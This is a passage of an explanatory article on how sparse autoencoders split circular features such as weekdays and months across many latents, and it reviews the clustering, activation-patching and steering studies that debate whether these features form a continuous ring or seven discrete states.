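# How sparse autoencoders split circular and multidimensional features across many latents

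## Sparse autoencoders and features with more than one dimension

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a language, a topic or the first letter of a word. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out how a trained network computes by examining its internals. It has spread quickly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies that apply it to language.

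An SAE gives each latent a single direction, but some features that networks represent need more than one. The days of the week, for instance, can lie around a circle, which takes two directions to represent.

### Activations, directions and superposition

At each layer, a language model turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of $d$ numbers, called its activation, which later layers use in their computations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

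Directions have worked better for describing features. In some word representations, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues generalised this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) as the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction, the feature's strength determines how far the activation extends along it, and the vectors for features present together add.

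A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, yet a language model with a few thousand dimensions seems to represent far more features than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks that compressed five features into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, the network kept extra ones at overlapping angles. Overlapping features interfere with each other only when they occur together, and rare features seldom do.

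Superposition makes a network hard to interpret because the network has more feature directions than dimensions, and nothing in the activations marks which directions represent features.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE tackles that search with one layer in and one layer out. Write $x$ for an activation and $a$ for the vector of latents, the SAE's own units. Then

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, d_j .$$

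The encoder matrix $W_e$ and the offset $b_e$ compute one number per latent, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value $a_j$ by that latent's direction $d_j$ and adds the results to get the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. The number of directions, $m$, is the SAE's width, and it is usually much larger than $d$. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activations of 512 numbers each.

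Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j .$$

The squared error term favors accurate reconstructions. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, favors small activations, and in practice it drives most latents to exactly zero on any given input. Each $d_j$ has length one because otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, for example by halving the activations and doubling the length of each $d_j$.

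Each latent has a single direction $d_j$ and a value that is never negative, so it can push the reconstruction along $d_j$ but not in the opposite direction. Both properties matter for how an SAE represents circles. An SAE that does not group its latents is "flat".

The common versions differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents down:

- The L1 version uses the penalty above. It has a side effect, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out: it pulls every active latent's value towards zero, including the ones that ought to be large.
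- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged.
- TopK drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so that $k$ fixes the active budget directly.
- BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs. One input can then use more latents than another. After training, a fixed threshold takes over. The rule is still in current use, for example in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).
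- Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, take their sparsity from ReLU or BatchTopK and add nesting. The first few latents must rebuild the input alone, then a larger set that includes them must do the same, and so on up to full width. The loss adds up all these errors, which keeps early latents general.

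The rule also affects where in activation space a latent can respond. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues show that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent responds on one side of a flat boundary, while a TopK latent, which is active only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, responds inside an angular wedge. Either region covers an arc of a circle that passes through it.

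### Features that need more than one number

The linear representation hypothesis, as Elhage and colleagues worded it, combines two claims that need not both be true. Chris Olah, one of those colleagues, separated them in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that features are one-dimensional, and the second is that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah thinks the linear behaviour matters far more, because much of the field's method would need rebuilding without it, while most of the method would still work if features had several dimensions.

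*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) prompted the clarification. It found weekdays arranged in order around a circle inside two language models. Anyone can stack the values of two unrelated one-dimensional features into a pair and call the pair two-dimensional, so the paper's definition of a multidimensional feature excludes pairs that can be separated back into one-dimensional features.

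Let $z$ be the feature's value, a vector of $k$ numbers, on the inputs where the feature is active. Rotate it and shift it, then cut the result into two parts:

$$Rz + c = \begin{pmatrix} p \\ q \end{pmatrix}.$$

The feature is reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ make it either separable or a mixture. It is separable if $p$ and $q$ are statistically independent. It is a mixture if its distribution divides into disjoint pieces, one of which has fewer dimensions, as happens when $p$ and $q$ are never active together. A feature is irreducible, and so truly multidimensional, if no rotation and shift make it separable or a mixture.

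Engels and colleagues offer latitude and longitude as a plausible separable case. Place names carry both, but the two are independent, so they count as two features. Dog breeds could be a mixture if each breed has its own axis and each dog has only one breed, since no two axes would then be active at once. Points spread evenly around a circle are neither separable nor a mixture. They aren't separable because the two coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated. For example, when the horizontal coordinate is near its maximum, the vertical one must be near zero. They aren't a mixture because no straight line contains more than a small fraction of the points.

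Real activations are noisy, and the strict definition is awkward even for clean weekdays, because a line through any two of seven isolated points already cuts off a lower-dimensional piece. Engels and colleagues therefore grade the two conditions. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between $p$ and $q$ over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another; a high value means the parts stay entangled however one turns the axes. Their mixture index is the largest share of active inputs that fits inside a thin band,

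$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; \Pr\Big( |v \cdot z + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot z + c)^2\big]} \Big),$$

and a low value means that the points spread out through the space. Irreducibility becomes a matter of degree, with the cut-off left to judgement. It is also purely statistical. A feature can pass without the network making any use of its shape, and Engels and colleagues list this among the limits of their approach.

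With features of this kind, the picture of an activation changes only a little. In place of a sum of scaled directions there is a sum of vectors, each inside its own small subspace:

$$x = \sum_i V_i\, z_i .$$

The columns of $V_i$ span the subspace of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is zero whenever the feature is absent, so only a few terms are nonzero on any input. Superposition occurs when the subspace dimensions add up to more than $d$, and it involves nearly orthogonal subspaces instead of single directions. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of subspaces that fit can still grow exponentially with $d$, although the guaranteed exponent shrinks with the square of the subspace dimension. If that guarantee is close to the real limit, a network saves a lot of space by storing each feature in as few dimensions as possible.

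### The shape inside the subspace

A subspace is only the container. The weekday feature does not use its whole plane, just a ring in it. To describe such cases, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write activations as an additive mixture of manifolds, a manifold being a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \big( V_i\, \gamma_i(\theta_i) + b_i \big).$$

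Here $S$ is the small set of features present, $\theta_i$ is the current position of feature $i$ on its shape, $\gamma_i$ maps that position to coordinates, and $b_i$ is a fixed shift. When every shape is a ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues adopt the model because it is precise enough to prove things about and to build test data from, but they do not claim that networks follow it.

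The formula contains two different dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of entries in $\theta_i$, which is how many numbers are needed to locate a point on the shape. The subspace dimension is the number of coordinates that $\gamma_i$ returns, which is how many linear directions the shape occupies. For a circle, $\gamma(\theta) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ maps one angle to two coordinates, so the intrinsic dimension is one and the subspace dimension is two. A helix also has intrinsic dimension one, but its subspace dimension is three. A sphere has intrinsic dimension two and subspace dimension three, while both dimensions are two for a flat disk.

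An SAE's decoder is linear, so its directions must span the whole subspace a feature occupies. A single latent can't reconstruct a circle by encoding the angle, because converting an angle to a position requires a sine and a cosine, and the decoder can only scale and add fixed vectors.

### Seven weekdays and a list of directions

Suppose the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, with Monday at $(1, 0)$. Tuesday is then at about $(0.62, 0.78)$, Wednesday at about $(-0.22, 0.97)$ and Thursday at about $(-0.90, 0.43)$. Friday, Saturday and Sunday are the reflections of Thursday, Wednesday and Tuesday across the horizontal axis.

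One coordinate cannot distinguish all seven days, because Tuesday and Sunday both measure 0.62 along Monday's direction. Two ordinary coordinates can, but an SAE's latents cannot be negative. A latent pointing right and another pointing up therefore cover only the quarter circle between them, which contains only Monday and Tuesday. Ignoring the shared offset $b_d$, covering a whole plane with non-negative amounts takes at least three directions.

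Four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, represent every point on the circle exactly. Monday requires one of them and every other day requires two, but none of the four corresponds to a recognisable day.

Seven latents can also reconstruct the days of the week exactly. Each latent is aimed at one day, with its encoder offset set so that the neighbouring days, at 0.62 of the full reading, don't activate it. Every input then activates one latent, and each latent has an obvious name. However, the circle is no longer visible from the list of latents, because only the angles between the decoder directions show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

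Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, so that measure can't distinguish them. Bhalla and colleagues use the term capture when one small set of latents is shared across the shape, and tiling when different latents cover different stretches of it. They divide tiling into shattering, where the sets of active latents hardly overlap, and dilution, where many redundant latents overlap.

### Splitting a category and tiling a shape

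Tiling resembles feature splitting, which SAE researchers had noticed before anyone looked for circular features. Bricken and colleagues gave it that name after finding that families of narrower latents replaced single latents as they widened their SAEs. At width 512, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. At width 4,096 there were three, one responding more to letters, one more to digits and one to strings that encoded ordinary readable text. At 16,384 there were many more. Splitting is not always harmful. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with separate latents for words starting with capital "L" and with small "l". Describing the model's spelling knowledge with either one latent or two seems reasonable here.

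Absorption, a related but more misleading problem, occurs when a feature's main latent does not activate on some inputs because another latent has taken over its role there. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with "S" well but did not activate on "short", where a latent specific to that word activated instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but the latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" information. After they removed the "S" component from its direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling answer.

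Chanin and colleagues reproduced the cause in a small SAE with four latents, trained on synthetic activations built from four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Then they let one feature occur only in the presence of another, as "short" occurs only where "starts with S" does. The general feature's latent now switched off whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent took on the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE could then represent both features with one active latent instead of two, with no loss of accuracy.

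Both phenomena concern categories with subcategories, which differ geometrically from shapes such as circles. Bussmann and colleagues note that every comma is a punctuation mark, so when a punctuation latent splits, the direction of each resulting latent includes the punctuation direction. Averaging those directions recovers the parent direction, whereas the seven weekday directions on a circle centred at zero cancel out when averaged. The latents that tile the circle have a plane in common, which no single latent can represent. Actual weekday representations can have both kinds of structure. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found an additional direction for overall intensity, which makes the shape more like a cone than a flat ring, so the weekday latents could share a parent direction and also tile a circle.

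A continuous feature's shape doesn't determine how many latents an SAE should split it into. Base64 letters and digits are distinct categories whatever the SAE's width, but a continuous circle has no natural boundaries. Eight arcs cover it as well as seven, and rotating all of them by half an arc's width gives an equally good tiling. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as one reason why two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues similarly wondered whether splitting continued as width increased because some features had shapes with no unique description in a finite number of directions.

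Weekdays fall between the two cases because they form a circle but also have seven separate names. A latent for Tuesday can reasonably be described both as a subcategory of "day of the week" and as an arc of that circle. Olah suggests looking between the named days to tell which description fits better. If a model's representation of "midnight on Tuesday" lies between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of one continuous feature, in which case seven separate latents leave out part of what the model represents.

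## Weekday, month and year circles recovered from clusters of latents

An SAE's list of latents does not show which of them cover parts of the same shape, so Engels and colleagues first clustered the latents and then examined each cluster's geometry. They found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. The weekday circle has since become the standard example of a multidimensional feature in a language model, although researchers still disagree about what it is.

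### Sorting latents by direction

The sorting relies on a prediction about how an SAE handles a two-dimensional feature. If only two latents covered the feature's plane, both would have to be active on most inputs that contain the feature. Otherwise, many of the feature's values would lie on a single line and the feature would count as a mixture. Two active latents incur a larger sparsity penalty than one, so Engels and colleagues argue that training tends to produce many latents whose directions spread through the plane, with few needed for any one input. Some of these directions must be close together, so a search can look for latents with similar directions.

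The measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert},$$

which is 1 for two decoder directions that coincide, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. The simplest version of the method links every pair of latents whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. The members of a cluster need not all resemble each other. In the example with seven evenly spaced weekday latents, Monday's direction is nearly opposite to Thursday's (a cosine of −0.90), but each day's cosine with the next is 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 leaves a chain that runs all the way round. With five evenly spaced latents, neighbours would have a cosine of only 0.31 and the chain would break. The method works best, then, when the SAE has tiled the circle finely.

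Some theory supports using cosine similarity to infer a feature's shape. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley argue in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) that the cosine similarity of two representations may encode the length of the shortest path between them along a feature's manifold. But their theory is about activations, which an SAE's decoder directions only approximate.

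Engels and colleagues used two versions of the clustering step. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, they took about 25,000 latents from an existing SAE for layer 7. They sorted these into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, which divides items into a preset number of groups using the eigenvectors of their similarity matrix. For the larger Mistral 7B, they trained their own SAEs, each with 65,536 latents, on more than a billion tokens. Spectral clustering was hard to run on that many latents, so they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5 and took each connected set as a cluster. At layer 8 this gave about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents each.

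The threshold matters more than the number of neighbours. A low threshold merges all the latents into one cluster, and a high one puts each latent in its own cluster. The weekday cluster appears fairly consistently across a range of thresholds in between.

To isolate what a cluster contributes, Engels and colleagues next ran the SAE on a large set of activations, set every latent outside the cluster to zero and kept the decoder's output. They skipped inputs on which no latent in the cluster was active. Zeroing the other latents removes whatever they represent about the token, which would otherwise obscure a two-dimensional shape in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

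They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most, in descending order. Plotting the points on pairs of these components reveals a ring if there is one. On synthetic activations with two planted circles, the whole procedure recovered both almost exactly.

To rank clusters without relying on the eye, they computed the separability index $S$ and the mixture index $M_\epsilon$ of each cluster on components 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 4 and 5. They averaged each index over these planes and scored the cluster by

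$$S\,(1 - M_\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon = 0.1 .$$

To compute $S$, they rotated the axes through 1,000 angles and estimated the mutual information at each on a 40 by 40 grid. To compute $M_\epsilon$, they used gradient descent to find the thin band that held the most points. A high score means that the points neither separate into independent coordinates nor concentrate along a line.

### Three circles and few others

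In GPT-2, the weekday, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Combining the two indices differently put them 8th, 105th and 12th, so the months' high rank depends partly on the formula. Engels and colleagues had already picked out all three by eye after looking through about 500 of the clusters, so the ranking serves only as a check on the indices.

Engels and colleagues measured a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475 on components 2 and 3 of the weekday cluster. The mixture index means that one thin band contains nearly half of the points. Seven equally common points on a perfect ring would give about 0.29, because a line can pass through at most two of them. The real points are more concentrated, possibly because many weakly active ones lie near the centre. The weekday cluster still scored better on both indices than a typical cluster.

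The circle appears on components 2 and 3 because the first component is the intensity direction, which makes the shape more like a cone. Olah's note for Anthropic gives a reason to expect a cone. As a feature weakens, every point on its shape moves along a ray towards a common zero. When a ring of values varies in strength, the angle therefore represents the day, and the distance from the cone's tip represents the strength.

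Mistral 7B also yielded circles for days and months. Its day circle included a "weekend" representation between Saturday and Sunday, and its month circle included seasons, with "winter" between December and January. GPT-2's circles had no comparable additions.

Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of the Mistral clusters and found no other obviously interesting shape that was clearly irreducible. In GPT-2, eight clusters scored higher than the weekday cluster but were harder to interpret. Two high-ranking clusters, for the tokens "such" and "B", were partly grouped by the next token, which might reflect the model's predictions of upcoming text.

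Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few other cases. They suggest that they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, that most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, that their clustering may be too weak, or that few such features may exist. Their search could not distinguish between these possibilities. They looked at two-dimensional projections, which suit a ring but can hide a three-dimensional surface, and earlier work on small networks trained for modular arithmetic had led researchers to expect circles. They also grouped latents by direction alone, ignoring which ones are active together, a limitation that later critics of cosine clustering have emphasized. The shortage of further examples is therefore only weak evidence that language models have few such features, and somewhat better evidence that the search was limited.

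### Moving a model from one day to another

To test whether models use the circles in their activations, Engels and colleagues gave the models calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They used 49 weekday problems, pairing each day with offsets of one to seven, and 144 month problems, pairing each month with offsets of one to twelve.

| | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
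|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than chance on the weekday and month sums, so a circular representation is not enough for a model to do this arithmetic. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 are exactly one day early, and 17 of its 19 wrong month answers are one month early. Both larger models failed when the same sums were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

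The main test was a form of activation patching, in which a researcher overwrites part of an activation and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Engels and colleagues took the activations at the weekday token and reduced them to their top five principal components. They then fitted a linear map $P$ from those components to a unit circle, with day number $\alpha$ at

$$c(\alpha) = \big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big).$$

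To replace one day with another day $\alpha'$, they started from the average activation $\bar{x}$ over all prompts and moved only its circular reading:

$$x^{*} = \bar{x} + W^\top P^{+}\big(c(\alpha') - P W \bar{x}\big).$$

Here the rows of $W$ are the five principal directions, and $P^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$, which converts a position on the circle back into components. The patched activation contains only two numbers specific to the new day, its coordinates on the circle, and no information about the original day.

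An intervention succeeds if the model's answer changes to the one that fits the new day. Engels and colleagues measured this by the logit difference, the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative value means a stronger effect. In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, setting the circle's two coordinates had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation. It usually worked better than replacing all five components, but that comparison favors the circle because the five-component patch left the rest of the activation in place, including any other copy of the original day. The effect faded after layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

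The circle in that experiment came from a probe fitted to the calendar prompts. Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle from the SAE clusters also works by fitting a second probe within the plane of Mistral's weekday cluster at layer 8. Patching in that plane gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the original probe. When they applied both layer 8 probes, unchanged, at layer 6, the original probe stopped working, with a difference of 0.029, while the probe in the SAE plane gave −2.32.

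This is some of the best evidence that clusters of latents correspond to real structure in the model. The SAE was trained on general text, so it was unlikely to fit the quirks of 49 prompts at one layer, and the plane from its weekday cluster generalized where the purpose-built probe did not. However, the comparison covers only one task in one model.

Patching shows that the model reads the day from this plane, but not that it computes the answer by rotating around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the later calculation in Llama 3.1 8B and found that it uses ordinary addition. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

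Their evidence comes from moving activations between tasks. When they took the internal sum from "6 + 8 =" and inserted it into a month question, the model tended to answer February. Conversely, inserting the activation from a month question into an addition prompt produced 14. The sums 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced them modulo 12. Even when the model got a month question wrong, the inserted activation produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The addition happens at the final token in layer 18, in a set of 28 neurons that the model also uses for plain sums. A circle for the answer becomes reliably detectable at that token only at layers 22 to 25.

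The two sets of results are compatible. Changing the day at the input token changes the input to the calculation, so the answer should change accordingly whether the model rotates or adds. But Engels and colleagues' stronger claim, that these circles are the fundamental unit of computation in the tasks, does not hold, at least for Llama 3.1 8B. The circle stores the input and, later, the answer, while the arithmetic in between uses other representations. Those are also circular, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than weeks. Nobody has yet traced Mistral 7B in the same detail.

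### Seven directions in a ring

This evidence is also consistent with a simpler description, in which the model has seven one-dimensional features, one for each weekday, whose directions happen to lie in order around a circle in a plane. An SAE with one latent per day would then have found the correct features, and the circle would only describe how their directions are arranged.

It makes sense that weekday directions lie near each other, since weekdays are similar in meaning. But the usual account of superposition, which treats overlap between features as interference that a network minimizes, doesn't explain why Tuesday falls between Monday and Wednesday. If the arrangement carries information, a list of accurately labeled latents is an incomplete description of the activations, because nobody could rebuild the arrangement from the labels.

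Two recent lines of work explain the order by the statistics of text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in each passage of Wikipedia. Every feature is one-dimensional by construction, because a word is either present or absent. The twelve month words nevertheless formed a circle inside the autoencoder. Months that are close in the calendar tend to appear in the same passages, and the network saves capacity by using each word to help reconstruct the words that appear with it, as "December" does for "Christmas". So separate on-off features can form an ordered ring with no continuous variable in the network's input.

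Whether features form a ring depends on how tightly the network has to compress them. Prieto and colleagues also tested twelve synthetic features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six internal dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposed pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to the others. A penalty on large weights, which is common in language model training, also pushes networks towards arrangements that exploit correlation.

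Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle mathematically for word embeddings, the vectors that simpler models assign to words. They start from an observed regularity: how often two months occur together, relative to how common each one is, depends almost entirely on the time between them. If month $i$ sits at angle $\theta_i$ on the calendar, its embedding is then proportional to

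$$\big(a_1\cos\theta_i,\ a_1\sin\theta_i,\ a_2\cos 2\theta_i,\ a_2\sin 2\theta_i,\ a_3\cos 3\theta_i,\ \dots\big).$$

The first pair of coordinates forms the circle. Later pairs go round two, three or more times a year, with amplitudes $a_n$ that shrink as $n$ grows.

The formula shows why the dispute is hard to settle from the seven weekdays alone. Seven evenly spaced days have three such pairs, which make six dimensions, the most that seven points can span around their average. If co-occurrence falls off very quickly with distance, the amplitudes are nearly equal and the seven points are almost equally far apart, like seven unrelated features. If it falls off slowly, the first pair dominates and the points form a ring. "Seven directions" and "a circle with overtones" can therefore describe the same points equally well, and they differ in degree.

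Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence in which two months occur together, and the circle survived at moderate embedding sizes. They explain this by a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects how often months occur with a great many other words. On this account, the discrete month names get their order from something continuous in the world. But this explanation is about text, and a model could learn the order without being able to represent any date between the named months.

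Olah's note suggests that the choice between describing one multidimensional feature and many one-dimensional ones may be partly a matter of convenience. We can always treat a multidimensional feature as an infinite collection of one-dimensional features, one for each ray of the cone. The continuous description would be more natural if no particular set of rays stood out. For weekdays, seven rays might well stand out, and we could check by looking between the named days, as Olah suggests.

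### Between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues report that, in the reconstructed activations, weekdays mostly bunch at the corners of a heptagon and months at the corners of a dodecagon, with gaps between the corners. The gaps could simply reflect a lack of suitable inputs, since ordinary text rarely names a point between Monday and Tuesday.

When Mistral's layer 30 activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" were projected onto the plane of the unmodified weekdays, the very early version of each day shifted towards the day before, and the very late version towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. These shifts would be expected if the model represented time on a continuous circle, but not if it had seven unrelated weekday features. The experiment did not establish how large a shift would count as meaningful or whether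 the model uses it.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found more evidence for continuity in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven average weekday activations in Llama 3.1 8B and steered the model's activations along it in 50 small steps. The model's probabilities shifted smoothly from each day to the next. When they steered in a straight line across the ring instead, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Distances along the curve also had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between the model's output distributions.

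Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, then tested both results directly and concluded against a continuous ring. They first used prompts that gave a clock time and a weekday, and reproduced the drift that Engels and colleagues had seen, with early hours moving the weekday towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. But the drift never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the weekday by similar amounts. The model does represent the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lies outside the weekday plane.

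They also tested whether the small drift has any effect. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation halfway towards a neighbouring day, and the hour that the model predicted next changed by less than 0.02 hours. A move of equal size along the separate early–late direction changed it by between one and two hours. If position on the ring encoded the time within a day, the halfway move should have had a large effect.

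Another explanation for the smooth steering is that Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of 32, where the activation already encodes the answer and little computation remains, so a blend of two days turns almost directly into a blend of two output probabilities. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead, the response came in steps, changing little near each weekday and rapidly in between. They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters layer 28 and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one around each day, extending outwards like spokes. For movement around the ring, Llama 3.1 8B was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at them. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL, where the pattern was absent for movement in other directions.

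Low sensitivity is an indirect sign, because it may not reliably mark the activations a model normally produces. Part of the pattern also comes from the weekday words among the model's possible outputs, although the pattern persisted when Gupta and colleagues excluded those words.

They therefore also searched natural text, using 49,678 web excerpts that each ended in a weekday. At first the activations for each day looked widely scattered, and many seemed to fall between days. The researchers then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. This removed most of the scatter and left seven distinct clusters, because the surrounding text had been shifting the whole ring without rotating it.

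Their experiment on uncertainty gives the best evidence on whether the model uses one circular feature or seven linear ones. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" divide the model's confidence between two days. If the days formed a continuous ring, activations would fall on the arc between them. If they were seven features that add in the ordinary way, both days would be partly active and their sum would also fall between the two directions. When the days were two or three apart, activations instead stayed near one day's spoke and moved inwards as confidence dropped. When the prompt favoured the other day, most of them aligned with the other spoke. For adjacent days, the spokes were too close together to distinguish these outcomes.

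The evidence points to weekdays being seven mutually exclusive states that share a plane. The arcs between days seem to carry little that the model uses, which supports the seven-feature reading. But the circular reading is right that the days are not independent, because changing two shared coordinates is enough to switch a model from one day to another, and those coordinates also record the order of the days. The graded definition from Engels and colleagues does not require continuity, though they said it would strengthen the case. An SAE with one latent per weekday would lose little except the order of the days, which its list of latents would not show.

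The conclusion about weekdays may not extend to months and years. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them. Seasons, by contrast, span months and fall between them, and at least one season word, "winter", has a representation in Mistral that falls in a gap between months. But nobody has run the same sensitivity and steering tests on months.

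Years are less like a circle than weekdays or months, since 1999 does not lead back to 1900. For quantities that run from a beginning to an end, Karkada and colleagues derive an open curve that ripples through many dimensions and traces looping figures when plotted on pairs of principal components. They found such figures in word embeddings of historical years. The ring of years in GPT-2 that Engels and colleagues plotted on components 3 and 4 may be one such view of an open curve.

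## Why sparsity favours many latents on one circle

Sparsity favours giving each weekday its own latent, whether the model represents the days as seven separate states or as points on a continuous ring. In the earlier example, four latents pointing right, up, left and down rebuilt all seven days exactly, and so did seven latents, one per day. With four latents, most days need two active latents, and the activations for a day add up to 1.27 on average. With seven, each day needs only one active latent, with an activation of exactly 1.

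Engels and colleagues explained tiling by arguing informally that sparsity favours one active latent over two. Their argument combines two different pressures. One is a tight limit on the number of active latents, which leaves too few for each feature. The other is the L1 penalty, which makes extra latents worthwhile even when a few would suffice and nothing limits how many are active. Both pressures are easier to see on a continuous circle than on seven points, because no finite set of latents can include one for every value.

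### One active latent at a time

Suppose that only one latent may be active on each input. Since its value can't be negative, it can reach only the points on a ray from the centre. If a point on the unit circle lies at an angle $\delta$ from that ray, the best the latent can do is take the value $\cos\delta$, which leaves an error of length $\sin\delta$. With $N$ evenly spaced latents, the worst-placed point is halfway between two neighbours, at an angle $\pi/N$ from each, so

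$$\text{worst error} = \sin(\pi/N).$$

Keeping the worst error below 0.1, a tenth of the radius, takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315. Seven latents leave a worst error of 0.43, so a set that reconstructs seven named days perfectly would reconstruct the times between them badly.

SAEs train on the average squared error, which behaves in a similar way. For one active latent it is

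$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/N)}{2\pi/N}\right) \approx \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\pi}{N}\right)^2,$$

or 0.18 with four latents, 0.05 with eight and 0.003 with 32. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ can reach these values on a lone circle. If each latent's encoder direction matches its decoder direction, the nearest latent has the largest reading, and that reading is $\cos\delta$, the best possible amount.

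If a second latent can be active, three latents spaced 120 degrees apart are enough, because every point on the circle lies between two of them and some positive combination of those two reconstructs it exactly. So a circle needs many latents only if the number that can be active for it is smaller than the dimension of its subspace.

In a real activation, a circular feature shares the limit on active latents with other features. Suppose an activation contains a point on each of two unit circles, in perpendicular planes, and the SAE can activate only two latents in total. If it uses both on one circle, it reconstructs that circle's point exactly but misses the other, for a squared error of 1. If it uses one on each, the average squared error is 0.36 with four latents available per circle, 0.10 with eight and 0.006 with 32. Adding latents therefore reduces the error even though only two can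 be active. If four could be active, four latents per circle would already give zero error, so adding more wouldn't improve the reconstruction.

### How the number grows with dimension

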